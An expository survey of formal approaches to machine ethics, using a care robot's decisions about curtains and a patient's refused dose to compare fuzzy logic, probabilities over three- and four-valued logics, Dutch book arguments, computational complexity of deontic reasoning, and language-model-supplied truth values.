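
For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, each with three labels, such as low, medium and high. Someone must assign a level of distress to each of the 81 combinations. Assadi and Inverardi count up to 243 possible rules, since each combination could lead to any of three levels. The controller uses the minimum to find how strongly each rule applies, then averages the typical values of the levels, which are 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high.

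In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the result is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the resident counts as highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains. They chose 0.6 because they judged that high distress dominates above it. If a designer instead set the threshold at 0.65, halfway between the typical values for medium and high distress, the robot would keep the curtains closed.

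The membership curves raise similar doubts. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate from 90 to 153 beats per minute counts as fully medium, and only a rate above 180 counts as fully high. These figures match common exercise guidance, which sets the maximum at 220 minus age and the target range at 50% to 85% of that maximum. A resident of that age lying in bed with a heart rate of 150 would therefore be rated "medium", although that rate would alarm most nurses.

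Assadi and Inverardi present the method as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas, but the fuzzy part determines only whether the resident is highly distressed. The order of the if-then rules already gives high distress priority over privacy. From their review of earlier work, they conclude that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored". This is still true after their own example, because they leave out the arithmetic behind the 0.635 and report no test with residents, nurses or ethicists. A reasonable first test would be to show nurses the readings of real residents, ask which residents are highly distressed, and compare their answers with the controller's output. The researchers would have to ask separately whether high distress should outweigh privacy, and probably ask residents as well as nurses.

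## Probabilities defined over non-classical logics

A designer can use a non-classical logic and probabilities together. In ordinary probability theory, a credence is a weighted average. You list the ways things might be, give each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, score the statement 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false, and average the scores. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, explains 1 and 0 as the credences that an all-knowing agent would have, since such an agent would be certain of every truth and give falsehoods no credence at all. If a logic has a third truth value, we have to decide how strongly an all-knowing agent would believe a statement with that value. We can then average as before:

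P(*S*) = *c*(*w*₁) × |*S*|₁ + *c*(*w*₂) × |*S*|₂ + …

Here *c*(*w*₁) is the weight of the first possibility, and |*S*|₁ is the all-knowing agent's credence in *S* if that possibility is the real one.

### Three levels for the third value

Suppose the care robot was across a dim room when it saw its patient push the cup away. It gives weight 0.5 to a clear refusal, 0.2 to a borderline gesture made half asleep, and 0.3 to no refusal, where she was just reaching for her glasses. In the borderline case, "she refused" and "she did not refuse" both have the third value.

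Kleene's logic and LP treat this case differently, although they have the same truth tables. So does symmetric logic, which uses those tables too but accepts an inference only if both of the others accept it. Williams gives each logic its own level of belief for the third value:

| Logic | Reading of the third value | Level | "She refused" | "She did not refuse" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene | Neither true nor false | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
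| LP | Both true and false | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Symmetric | Half-true | ½ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The sums follow a general pattern. Let *t*, *o* and *f* be the total weights of the cases where a statement is true, has the third value, or is false, so that *t* + *o* + *f* = 1. The credences in the statement and its negation are then:

- Kleene: *t* and *f*, which add up to 1 − *o*, so at most 1.
- LP: *t* + *o* and *f* + *o*, which add up to 1 + *o*, so at least 1.
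- Symmetric: *t* + *o*/2 and *f* + *o*/2, which add up to exactly 1.

If there are no borderline cases, *o* is 0 and all three logics give ordinary probabilities. A robot that is sure exactly one of its two moral theories is correct can therefore keep its credences of 0.45 and 0.55 in any of them.

This construction avoids the problem with treating credences as degrees of truth, because doubt affects only the weights and vagueness affects only the levels. Suppose one robot was out of the room and thinks a clear refusal and no refusal equally likely, while another watched a borderline gesture from close by. In symmetric logic, both have credence 0.5 that she refused, but the first has credence 0 that she both refused and did not, while the second has credence 0.5. A designer can check the credence in this contradiction to decide whether to look for witnesses.

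The level for the third value can also change what the robot does. Suppose overriding a clear refusal does 20 points of harm, and the dose does 13 points of good. If the robot multiplies 20 by its credence that she refused, the expected harm is 10 with Kleene's level, 12 with the symmetric level and 14 with LP's, so only the LP robot withholds the dose. The three robots agree on how likely each kind of gesture was, but they in effect count the harm of overriding a borderline refusal as 0, 10 and 20 points respectively. How much harm to count is a moral judgement, which a designer may make without noticing when choosing a logic.

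Some readings of the third value don't supply a level. If it means "unknown", an all-knowing agent would never come across it, and the robot's ignorance should be represented in the weights. Tim Maudlin, who uses Kleene's logic for paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", holds that the third value gives no guidance about what to believe, so on his view there is no level to average.

### Which laws of probability survive

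Many familiar laws of probability still hold if we replace classical entailment with a suitable alternative. Williams says that *A* entails *B* if the all-knowing agent's credence in *B* is never lower than its credence in *A*. Anyone whose credences are weighted averages of the all-knowing agent's possible credences has at least as much credence in *B* as in *A*. In all three logics, the credences in *A* and *B* have the same sum as the credences in "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*". For example, the LP robot's credences of 0.7 and 0.5 sum to 1.2, as do its credences of 1 in "she refused or she did not" and 0.2 in "she refused and she did not".

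Supervaluationism, a different approach to vagueness, breaks this last law. It counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. When the gesture is borderline, neither "she refused" nor "she did not refuse" is true, but "she refused or she did not" is. If the all-knowing agent gives credence 1 to truths and 0 to everything else, a robot that is sure the gesture was borderline has credence 0 in each of the first two statements and 1 in the third. This suits the instruction to write a note "if she has refused or has not refused", which a robot using Kleene's tables would ignore in unsettled cases.

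Supervaluationism produces the credences that AI researchers call Dempster–Shafer belief functions. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) extends these functions to contradictory evidence, for agents who cannot give every event a probability.

A designer may also be unsure which logic is right. Suppose you are certain that the gesture was borderline, and you divide your credence equally between classical logic and Kleene's logic with level 0. Your credence in "she refused or she did not" should then be 0.5, but classical logic requires 1, and Kleene's logic requires 0 in this case. Williams suggests averaging over every possibility that the agent takes seriously, whichever logic it belongs to. This puts few limits on the agent's credences overall, but if the agent comes to accept classical logic, its updated credences will obey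 the classical laws.

### Separate support for and against

Belnap and Dunn's four-valued logic allows evidence to be missing or contradictory. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) defines probabilities for this logic by giving an ordinary weight to each state in a set. Each state may support a claim, its negation, both or neither. The support for a claim is the total weight of the states that support it, and this does not determine the support against it, which is the total weight of the states that support its negation.

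Suppose a care company owns ten ethics guidelines, each with weight 0.1, and the robot looks up the claim "covert dosing wrongs a patient who can decide for herself". Here are two possible collections:

| | Only affirm it | Only deny it | Do both in different passages | Do not mention it | (Support for, support against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse collection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | (0.1, 0.1) |
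| Contradictory collection | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | (0.9, 0.9) |

A robot that stored only the balance of support would record 0.5 in each case, so it could not tell missing guidance from contradictory guidance. Klein and colleagues also give a claim four numbers: pure belief, pure disbelief, uncertainty and conflict. These are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0 for the sparse collection, and 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.8 for the contradictory one. Calculating all four requires both the pair and the support for the contradiction "it wrongs her and it does not".

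A defender of classical probability could reply that a robot can store how much evidence it has as well as a credence. Suppose the robot estimates the chance that the next guideline to take a side will affirm the claim, using Laplace's rule of adding one imaginary case to each side. With one statement on each side, the estimate is 0.5, and one more affirmation raises it to 0.6. With nine on each side, the estimate is also 0.5, but one more affirmation raises it only to about 0.52. This reply is fair. A designer can distinguish the two bodies of evidence without a new theory of probability, but the robot still has to store more than the single credence of 0.5.

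Like Belnap's values, the pairs record what the sources contain, not what is true, and a robot still needs a decision rule to act on them.

Dunn proposed an earlier version of these probabilities in 2010, which computed the numbers for "*A* and *B*" from those for *A* and *B*. Klein and colleagues object that this rule makes all statements independent, so learning one could never change the robot's view of another. Their own version drops the rule. In *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024) build logics for reasoning about such numbers and prove that checking whether a formula is valid is coNP-complete, as it is in classical propositional logic.

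### Updating and pooling

To update on a statement, a classical agent removes the possibilities where the statement is false and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Williams generalises this by multiplying each possibility's weight by the statement's level in that possibility and rescaling. Suppose the robot that watched from across the room uses symmetric logic, and a reliable nurse tells it that the patient refused. Its weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which rescale to about 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Its credence that the patient refused rises from 0.6 to about 0.92.

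The credence does not reach 1 because the gesture may have been only half a refusal. If the robot was already certain that the gesture was borderline, it keeps its credence at 0.5 after hearing the nurse's statement. Williams is surprised that an agent can learn a statement without becoming certain of it, and warns that ideas such as probabilistic independence will need re-examining. The result seems reasonable for a statement that the agent knows to be half-true.

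With Belnap and Dunn's logic, learning a claim may only slightly reduce the support against it. Suppose the robot learns that the hospital follows one of the guidelines that affirm the claim about covert dosing. In the contradictory collection, nine guidelines remain, and eight of them also deny the claim. The support for it rises to 1, while the support against it falls only from 0.9 to 8/9, or about 0.89. To remove the opposing support, the robot must also learn that the hospital's guideline doesn't deny the claim, which leaves one guideline. Klein and colleagues prove that the order of these two steps doesn't matter. They also define updates for an agent who learns a new probability for a claim. The order of those updates can matter, as it can in classical probability.

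The robot may also want to pool the views of several advisers. Suppose one adviser gives the pair (0.8, 0.2) for "a covert dose is acceptable here" and another gives (0.3, 0.7). Klein and colleagues consider five rules:

| Rule | Support for | Support against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Average | Average | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Credulous | Higher | Higher | (0.8, 0.7) |
| Cautious | Lower | Lower | (0.3, 0.2) |
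| Optimist | Higher | Lower | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Pessimist | Lower | Higher | (0.3, 0.7) |

The average hides the disagreement, whereas the credulous rule represents it as conflict and the cautious rule represents it as missing support. Klein and colleagues suggest the pessimist rule for testing whether a drug is safe, where a false reassurance is much worse than a false alarm. In *Belief based on inconsistent information*, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2020) recommend the cautious rule for a detective who relies on statements only to the extent that all the sources agree, and the credulous rule for one who thinks every source is perfectly reliable. If the credulous detective reaches a contradiction, she should conclude that her analysis of the case contains a mistake.

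Only averaging can safely be applied to each statement separately. Suppose one adviser is certain that the dose is acceptable, another is certain that it is not, and both give the contradiction "it is acceptable and it is not" support 0. The credulous rule gives the claim and its negation support 1 each and leaves the contradiction at 0. By the addition law, "it is acceptable or it is not" would then need support 2. Klein and colleagues avoid this by raising the contradiction's support to the lowest consistent value, here 1. If any source reports total conflict about a claim, the credulous result is also total conflict, whatever the other sources report.

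### Dutch books

The usual argument that credences should obey the laws of probability is that an agent whose credences break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair by its own credences but together guarantee a loss. Extending this argument to a three-valued logic requires a rule for paying out bets on statements with the third value. Suppose a bet with a stake of 1 pays 1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false, and the all-knowing agent's level of credence in it if it has the third value. Jeff Paris proved that an agent then avoids Dutch books exactly when its credences are weighted averages of those levels.

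In the first half of the proof, the agent's credences are weighted averages of the levels. If we use the same weights to average its profit on a bet across all the possibilities, the average payout equals the price, so the average profit is 0. The same is true of any set of bets, so no set can lose money in every case. For the other half, we can treat the agent's credences as a point in space, with one dimension for each statement. If they are not weighted averages of the levels, the point lies outside the shape that all such averages form. A flat surface then separates the point from the shape, and the bookmaker can use the tilt of that surface to choose stakes that make the agent lose money in every case.

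Daniele Mundici extended de Finetti's coherence result to Łukasiewicz logic with infinitely many degrees of truth. If bets on vague statements pay out in proportion to the statements' degree of truth, an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when its prices fit what Mundici called a state. A state gives fully true statements the value 1, and its values add up for statements that exclude each other under the Łukasiewicz rule for "and". *Encoding de Finetti's Coherence within Łukasiewicz Logic and MV-algebras* (Flaminio and Ugolini, 2023) describes the theory of states as a generalisation of probability theory. Under Mundici's result, an agent can have credences in fuzzy norms with the same protection against sure loss as credences in classical ones.

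#### A book against a symmetric-logic agent

Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, give a complete set of laws for symmetric logic and construct a book against an agent that breaks one of them. Let *x* stand for "she refused" and *y* for "she was competent". In classical probability, the credence in *x* equals the credence in "*x* and *y*" plus the credence in "*x* and not *y*". In symmetric logic, this would count the case where both *x* and *y* are half-true twice, so the law subtracts the credence in a double contradiction:

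P(*x*) = P(*x* ∧ *y*) + P(*x* ∧ ¬*y*) − P(*x* ∧ ¬*x* ∧ *y* ∧ ¬*y*)

Suppose the robot's credences are 1/3, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12, in that order. The right-hand side comes to 5/12, which is more than 1/3. A bookmaker can then offer four bets with a stake of 12, all at the robot's own prices:

- The robot sells a bet on *x* for 4.
- It sells a bet on the double contradiction for 1.
- It buys a bet on *x* ∧ *y* for 3.
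- It buys a bet on *x* ∧ ¬*y* for 3.

It receives 5 and pays 6, so it starts 1 down. The payouts then cancel out in every case:

| *x* | *y* | Bet on *x* | Bet on *x* ∧ *y* | Bet on *x* ∧ ¬*y* | Bet on double contradiction | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −12 | +12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | ½ | −12 | +6 | +6 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −12 | 0 | +12 | 0 | −1 |
| ½ | 1 | −6 | +6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
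| ½ | ½ | −6 | +6 | +6 | −6 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | −6 | 0 | +6 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

#### When the bookmaker uses another logic

Paris's theorem protects an agent only if the bookmaker's payouts are based on the same levels as the agent's credences. The LP robot has credence 0.7 that the patient refused and 0.5 that she did not. It pays 1.2 in total for two bets, one on each claim, with a stake of 1 each. With LP payouts, it loses 0.2 in the clear cases, where one bet pays out, and gains 0.8 in the borderline case, where both do. Its average profit is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

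But if the bookmaker settles bets classically, always declaring one of the two statements true and the other false, exactly one bet pays 1 and the robot loses 0.2 whatever happened. The Kleene robot loses 0.2 by selling both bets, because it asks only 0.8 for them and has to pay out 1. The symmetric robot's credences in the two statements add up to 1, so it loses nothing on this pair of bets. But it would pay 0.1 for a bet on the contradiction, which never pays out classically.

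A robot with classical credences is safe from Dutch books under all four payout rules, because its credences are averages in which the third value has no weight. It can still make bad bets. If it buys bets on both statements for a total of 1 and the bookmaker uses Kleene's level, it breaks even in the clear cases and loses 1 in the borderline case. This is not a Dutch book, because the loss is not certain.

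### Whether the prices are fair

Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that such Dutch books show anyone to be irrational. In their example, the robot must consider 4 a fair price for a bet that pays 12 if *x* is true and 6 if *x* is half-true. The usual reason to call a price fair is that the agent expects to break even. To calculate whether it will, the robot needs separate credences that *x* is fully true and that *x* is half-true, which it cannot get from a single credence of 1/3.

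A robot built the way Williams describes has a good answer, because it can use its weights for the possibilities to calculate the expected payout, which equals its credence times the stake. The robot in the worked book cannot give this answer, because no set of weights could produce its four credences. The argument therefore lacks support for exactly the agents it is meant to criticise.

The repair that Gil Sanchez and colleagues propose is to give each statement a credence for every truth value. In symmetric logic, the fair price for a stake of 1 is then the credence that the statement is fully true plus half the credence that it is half-true. They recreate their example with these credences:

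| Statement | Fully true | Half-true | False | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 9/36 | 6/36 | 21/36 | 1/3 |
| *x* ∧ *y* | 6/36 | 6/36 | 24/36 | 1/4 |
| *x* ∧ ¬*y* | 6/36 | 6/36 | 24/36 | 1/4 |
| Double contradiction | 2/36 | 2/36 | 32/36 | 1/12 |

The robot now has a reason to accept each price, but it still loses 1 on the same four bets in every case. Gil Sanchez and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind avoids such guaranteed losses if and only if its fair prices obey the laws of symmetric logic.

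They also consider bets on whether a statement has a particular truth value, which reveal more faults. Suppose a robot has credence 3/4 that "she refused" is fully true, but only 1/2 that "she refused or she did not" is fully true. Whenever the shorter statement is fully true, so is the longer one. A bookmaker sells the robot a bet on the full truth of the shorter statement for 3/4 and buys a bet on the full truth of the longer one from the robot for 1/2. The robot loses 1/4 if she clearly refused or the case is borderline, and 5/4 if she clearly did not refuse. Ordinary bets would not reveal this fault, because the robot's average prices can obey all the laws.

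Separate credences for each truth value also suit the care robot. The weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 are its credences that "she refused" is true, borderline and false. If a designer stores these three numbers instead of a single weighted average, the robot can tell a borderline gesture from a missing recording without looking up its credence in a contradiction. The designer can also change the level for the third value later, because the three numbers don't depend on it. Gil Sanchez and colleagues suggest a similar change for LP. They doubt that an all-knowing agent would simply have a credence of 1 in a statement that is both true and false. It may be more natural for the agent to be certain both that the statement is true and that it is false.

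### What could settle a bet on a moral claim

If the patient's gesture was clear, a recording could settle a bet on whether she refused. A bet on whether a covert dose would wrong her is much harder to settle, because no later event reveals the answer to everyone's satisfaction. The two sides could agree to accept an ethics committee's ruling, but they would then be betting on what the committee will decide. A robot with credence 0.55 that the dose would wrong her might give only a 30% chance that the committee will agree, and should then pay 0.3 for the bet. That price reflects the robot's prediction about the committee and may show very little about the robot's moral views.

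The rules for a deadlocked committee would also matter. The bookmaker could pay neither side, pay both in full, or pay each side half. These payouts correspond respectively to the levels in Kleene's logic, LP and symmetric logic. A more natural rule might be to cancel the bets and return the money. The LP robot that paid 1.2 for bets on a claim and its negation would then lose 0.2 if the committee reached a decision and nothing if it did not. The loss is not certain, so this is not a Dutch book, but the robot could not profit. Williams notes that his account does not cover cancelled bets, since no fixed payout represents getting back whatever you paid.

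A defender of the argument could say that nobody has to place a bet. On this reading, which Williams also describes, a Dutch book shows that an agent's opinions conflict, because its credences commit it to accepting a set of bets that it can see it should reject. This version works better for moral claims, since it requires only a judgment about what payout would be fair if the truth came out. But deciding whether both sides of a borderline moral claim deserve a payout is close to the original question of how to treat borderline cases. Someone who accepts LP and someone who accepts classical logic will decide differently, and under the theorem each will count as coherent by their own standards.

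Williams also discusses an argument that does not use bets. It measures how far an agent's credences are from those of an all-knowing agent. Suppose there are no borderline cases, and distance is the sum of the squared differences. Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 in a moral claim and its negation are then 0.34 away if the claim is true and 0.74 away if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.32 and 0.72 away, so they are more accurate either way. Williams explains that, on many ways of measuring distance, if credences are not weighted averages of the levels, some other credences are more accurate in every possible case. This argument doesn't require anyone to settle a bet, so it suits moral claims better than betting does. But it still depends on what the all-knowing agent's credences would be. If that agent would fully believe both sides of a borderline claim, 0.7 and 0.5 are acceptable credences.

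## The cost of specifying and computing each approach

For each of these methods, someone has to write down the norms, criteria, curves or scores, and then a computer has to work out what follows from them. The computing is easier to measure, but for a robot with three norms, writing the specification is more work.

Computer scientists measure the work of a computation by how fast it grows with the size of the problem. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If you only cared how each ingredient tastes by itself, you could check each one once. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious and taste awful together, so you would have to consider every combination to be sure of finding the best salad. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second.

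The standard classes of difficulty are:

- P: a program can solve the problem in time bounded by a fixed power of its size, such as *n*².
- NP-complete: the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. An example is whether a robot can obey every norm on a list.
- coNP-complete: the hardest problems for which a counterexample is quick to check. An example is whether a conclusion follows from a list of norms.
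- PSPACE-complete: the hardest problems that a program can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes.
- #P-hard: at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, when finding one may already be difficult.

Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lie outside P, but every known method for them can take exponentially long in the worst case.

| Formalism | Question | Complexity |
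|---|---|---|
| Classical propositional logic | Does this follow? | coNP-complete |
| Kleene's logic | Does this follow? | coNP-complete |
| LP | Does this follow? | coNP-complete |
| Łukasiewicz logic | Does this follow? | coNP-complete |
| Standard deontic logic | Is this formula valid? | PSPACE-complete |
| Input/output logic | Does this obligation follow? | At least NP-hard or coNP-hard |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Does this obligation follow? | P, for simple norms |
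| Probabilistic satisfiability | Could these credences all be right? | NP-complete |
| Bayesian networks | How probable is this? | #P-hard |

Stenseke collects the complexity results for deontic logics. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) describes standard deontic logic as the modal logic K with axiom D added. Richard Ladner's 1977 results show that checking validity in logics of this kind is PSPACE-complete. The extra difficulty comes from nesting, as in "it ought to be that it ought to be that p". The care robot's norms contain no nesting, so it needs at most one ideal world for each O in the formula when it looks for a counterexample. Checking validity is then only coNP-complete.

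For input/output logic, the robot has to search through sets of norms and, for each set, search again to check that it is consistent and as large as possible. Defeasible deontic logic is fast because its norms mention only single facts and their negations, with no "or" between them. Richer languages are harder to compute with. Stenseke notes that for part of the logic STIT ("seeing to it that"), which deontic logicians use to state who brings something about, no program can answer every question.

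Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any weighting of the possibilities could produce a given list of credences. Such a weighting exists exactly when an agent with those credences is safe from a Dutch book. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete. There may be exponentially many possibilities, but if any weighting works for n credences, then one works that gives positive weight to at most n + 1 possibilities, which is short enough to check in polynomial time.

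A Bayesian network records which facts depend on which, and a program uses it to calculate how probable one fact is given others. This calculation can be #P-hard because it can be used to count the solutions of a logical formula. If a fair coin toss decides whether each basic statement in the formula is true, the number of solutions equals the probability that the formula is true multiplied by the number of possible sequences of tosses.

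### Whether many-valued logics are cheaper

Designers often choose many-valued logics to make reasoning tractable (Cadoli and Schaerf, 1996, *On the complexity of entailment in propositional multivalued logics*). Whether this works depends on the robot's task.

Finding the value of one statement is fast in any finite-valued logic. A robot that already knows the values of ten facts needs nine truth-table look-ups to evaluate a condition that joins them, whether the logic has two values or four. Computing a verdict on an action is just as fast in Kulicki and Trypuz's systems, because the robot combines the norms' verdicts one at a time.

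Deciding what follows from a set of norms takes longer, because the robot has to allow for every way the unsettled facts could turn out. Extra truth values add more cases to consider. Twenty unsettled statements have about a million possible assignments with two truth values, 3.5 billion with three and 1.1 trillion with four.

Kleene's logic and LP make some questions trivial. No formula is always true in Kleene's logic, as *On Three-Valued Dependence-Like Logics* (2026) notes, because every formula has the value ½ when all its parts do. For the same reason, every formula can hold in LP, where ½ is designated. But a robot needs to know what follows from its norms, and neither logic makes that easier to compute in general. According to *Generating proof systems for three-valued propositional logics* (2024), LP has exactly the same logical truths as classical logic and differs only in inferences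 from premises. A fast program for LP entailment would therefore also identify classical logical truths quickly. In Kleene's logic, a formula can have the value 1 only if it can be true classically, so a fast program for entailment would also solve classical satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

Degrees of truth don't make reasoning easier to compute either. *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic* (2025) reports that satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete and entailment coNP-complete, as in classical propositional logic. Fuzzy logic is harder than classical logic when the norms include phrases such as "every patient", which require first-order logic. A program can list all the valid formulas of classical first-order logic, although none can decide whether any given formula is valid. *The Complexity of Fuzzy Logic* proves that validity in first-order Łukasiewicz logic is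 Π⁰₂-complete, so no program can list all its valid formulas.

The claim is true for some special forms of input. Cadoli and Schaerf found several cases in which entailment is in P, depending on the logic, the form of the statements and the relative sizes of the inputs. *Abductive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Framework* (2024) similarly shows that, in extensions of Belnap and Dunn's logic, entailment between simple terms is in P but becomes coNP-complete once arbitrary formulas can be added as premises.

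LP shows where such reductions in computation come from. Suppose every premise and the conclusion is a list of alternatives joined by "or", with "not" attached only to single statements. The conclusion then follows only if it contains a statement together with its negation, or if it includes every alternative from at least one premise. If neither condition is met, you can make all the conclusion's alternatives false and give every statement that doesn't appear in it the value *both*, and each premise will still hold. A program can check both conditions almost instantly.

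The test for LP never combines two premises in the way disjunctive syllogism does. LP takes little computation here because it does not allow that inference, which makes the classical problem hard. Kleene's logic allows the inference, and the problem stays hard on the same inputs. Logics that restore the inference to LP by assuming as few contradictions as possible are harder to compute than classical logic, because the program must also check, for each interpretation, that no other interpretation contains fewer contradictions.

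### Rules with exceptions

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, studied rules of the form "do this, unless that, in which case do something else". Their example is the rule Assadi and Inverardi's robot follows when a resident asks it to open the curtains, with the added duty to explain a refusal. They proved that deciding whether a list of such rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete, even if every condition and duty is a single statement or its negation. The problem remains hard in this case because "if not *A*, then *C*, unless *B*" amounts to "*A* or *B* or *C*", and deciding whether a list of such three-way alternatives can all be true together is a classic hard problem.

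They also found a fast case, but it requires every condition to be negative and every duty to be positive. The curtain rule doesn't qualify, because being asked is a positive condition. But the robot will usually have sensed whether the user has asked, is dressed and is distressed, so it can go through the rule once and stop at the clause that applies. The problem gets hard when many conditions are unknown, or when the duties from some rules appear in the conditions of others.

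Checking a rulebook for conflicts before anyone uses it is also hard in the worst case. *On the complexity of inconsistency measurement* (2019) notes that detecting a contradiction in classical propositional logic is coNP-complete, and that measuring how inconsistent a set is is harder still. But a designer can run such a check overnight, and a few dozen norms should rarely be a problem, since an ordinary computer can go through a million cases in seconds and modern solvers skip most of them. The MaxSAT translation for weighted norms relies on the same kind of solver.

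### Averaging and predicting

Once the scores exist, averaging over moral theories takes very little computation. The care robot needs six multiplications, one for each option on each theory, and 100 theories with 1,000 options would need 100,000. Variance normalisation and the Borda rule also run in polynomial time. The moral parliament may be an exception if its delegates bargain strategically. Stenseke reports that programs can quickly find some equilibria of a game, but that finding the one with the greatest joint benefit is NP-hard.

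Predicting what the options would lead to takes the most computation. If the robot can do one of five things at each of ten moments in an evening, it has 5¹⁰ plans to compare, or nearly 10 million, before it considers how the patient might react. The number of candidates grows the same way for the planner that decided whether Hal should steal insulin, because it compares whole policies. A rule such as "do not override a refusal" avoids this search, but somebody still has to recognise a refusal.

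Stenseke examines consequentialism, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics, finds intractable problems in all of them, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This seems right if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every possible problem. The conclusion has little bearing on a robot that has only three options and can call a person for help. Worst-case results also don't show how often the hard cases occur, and Stenseke points out that engineers usefully verify software with a logic that requires exponential time.

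Stenseke's argument from Rice's theorem is weaker. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Stenseke uses it to suggest, as a sceptical option, that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what its terms mean. But disagreement about a word does not make a problem undecidable. Nurses may disagree about what counts as "serious harm", but a program can still apply any one of their definitions.

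### What designers have to supply

| Approach | Inputs | For the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted norms | Norms, their conditions and their weights | 3 norms, 3 weights |
| Three or four truth values | Criteria for "neither" and "both", and a policy on which values trigger a norm | A criterion for half-asleep gestures |
| Paraconsistent logic | Norms, a choice of negation and a strategy for suspect conclusions | 3 norms, 1 strategy |
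| Fuzzy logic | Membership curves, rules and a threshold | 2 curves with 2 corners each, 2 rules, 1 threshold |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Credences, scores and exchange rates | 2 credences, 6 scores, 1 exchange rate |

These lists grow at different speeds. A fourth option would need two more scores but no new weights, as long as the existing norms cover it. With 10 theories and 50 options, the designer would need 500 scores. Fuzzy rules grow faster, since a fifth reading with three labels would triple the curtain robot's 81 combinations to 243. The designer also has to place the corners of the fuzzy curves carefully, because moving one corner can reverse the care robot's decision.

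Turning norms into formulas takes judgement, even though people already have them in writing. Troquard and colleagues devote a section to the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't imply that she misses it when she is there, since she may join remotely. Likewise, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't forbid opening them when she is undressed. An engineer who read it as a prohibition would add a norm that nobody wrote. "Tell" also needs attention, because it describes a request when the user tells the robot to open the curtains and a statement when the robot tells her why it can't.

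Furbach and colleagues give an example with four sentences: a certain person ought not to steal; he steals; if he steals, he ought to be punished; and if he does not steal, he ought not to be punished. They compare three standard translations into logic, which differ in whether "ought" covers a whole conditional or only its second half. One translation is contradictory. In each of the other two, one sentence follows from another and so adds nothing. Their theorem prover can detect these faults, but it can't show the designer which translation captures what people meant.

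They also used the prover on a case with two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay pain medication. Of four codes of ethics, only the one that forbade both actions guaranteed the best outcome. This kind of check is useful for a long code, but it relied on a ranking of the four outcomes that somebody had already entered, with "neither robot acts" at the top. The prover could not test whether that ranking was right.

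Setting credences and scores takes the most judgement. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose that AI systems use expected choiceworthiness when values such as truth and grace conflict and hard constraints don't settle the choice. They suggest rescaling each theory's scores so that the worst admissible option gets 0 and the best gets 1. In their example, a system chooses between a blunt and a gently framed medical answer, and changing the credences from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse the choice.

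This cannot happen under their rescaling when there are only two options. Each theory's top-ranked option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so each option's total equals the credence in the theory that ranks it first, and the first theory's top-ranked option wins both times. The reversal requires scores on a common scale, with between about 2.3 and 9 times as much at stake on the second theory as on the first. The designer would have to supply that ratio, which the rescaling removes.

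People could also teach a machine norms by stating them. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, develops a system that parses sentences such as "You should not eat in the library" into formal norms. It combines many people's statements as evidence of what a population believes, and uses a separate moral reasoner when deciding whether to adopt a norm. This saves work on individual norms, but the designer still has to supply the moral axioms.

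### Truth values from a language model

A language model can fill in any of these inputs in seconds, whether by translating a norm into a formula, rating the seriousness of a harm from 0 to 1, or scoring each option on each moral theory. Most of the work then shifts from writing the inputs to checking them.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner that gets its truth values this way. Whenever the logic needs the value of a basic statement, the program asks a language model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The two answers give four main results:

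| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | Both | True |
| **Cannot verify** | False | Neither |

Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic and prove that its proof system remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The proof works for any source of values, however bad, provided that each statement's value stays fixed. Because the model might answer differently if queried again, the program stores its first verdict on each statement and reuses it, which may also preserve a bad verdict.

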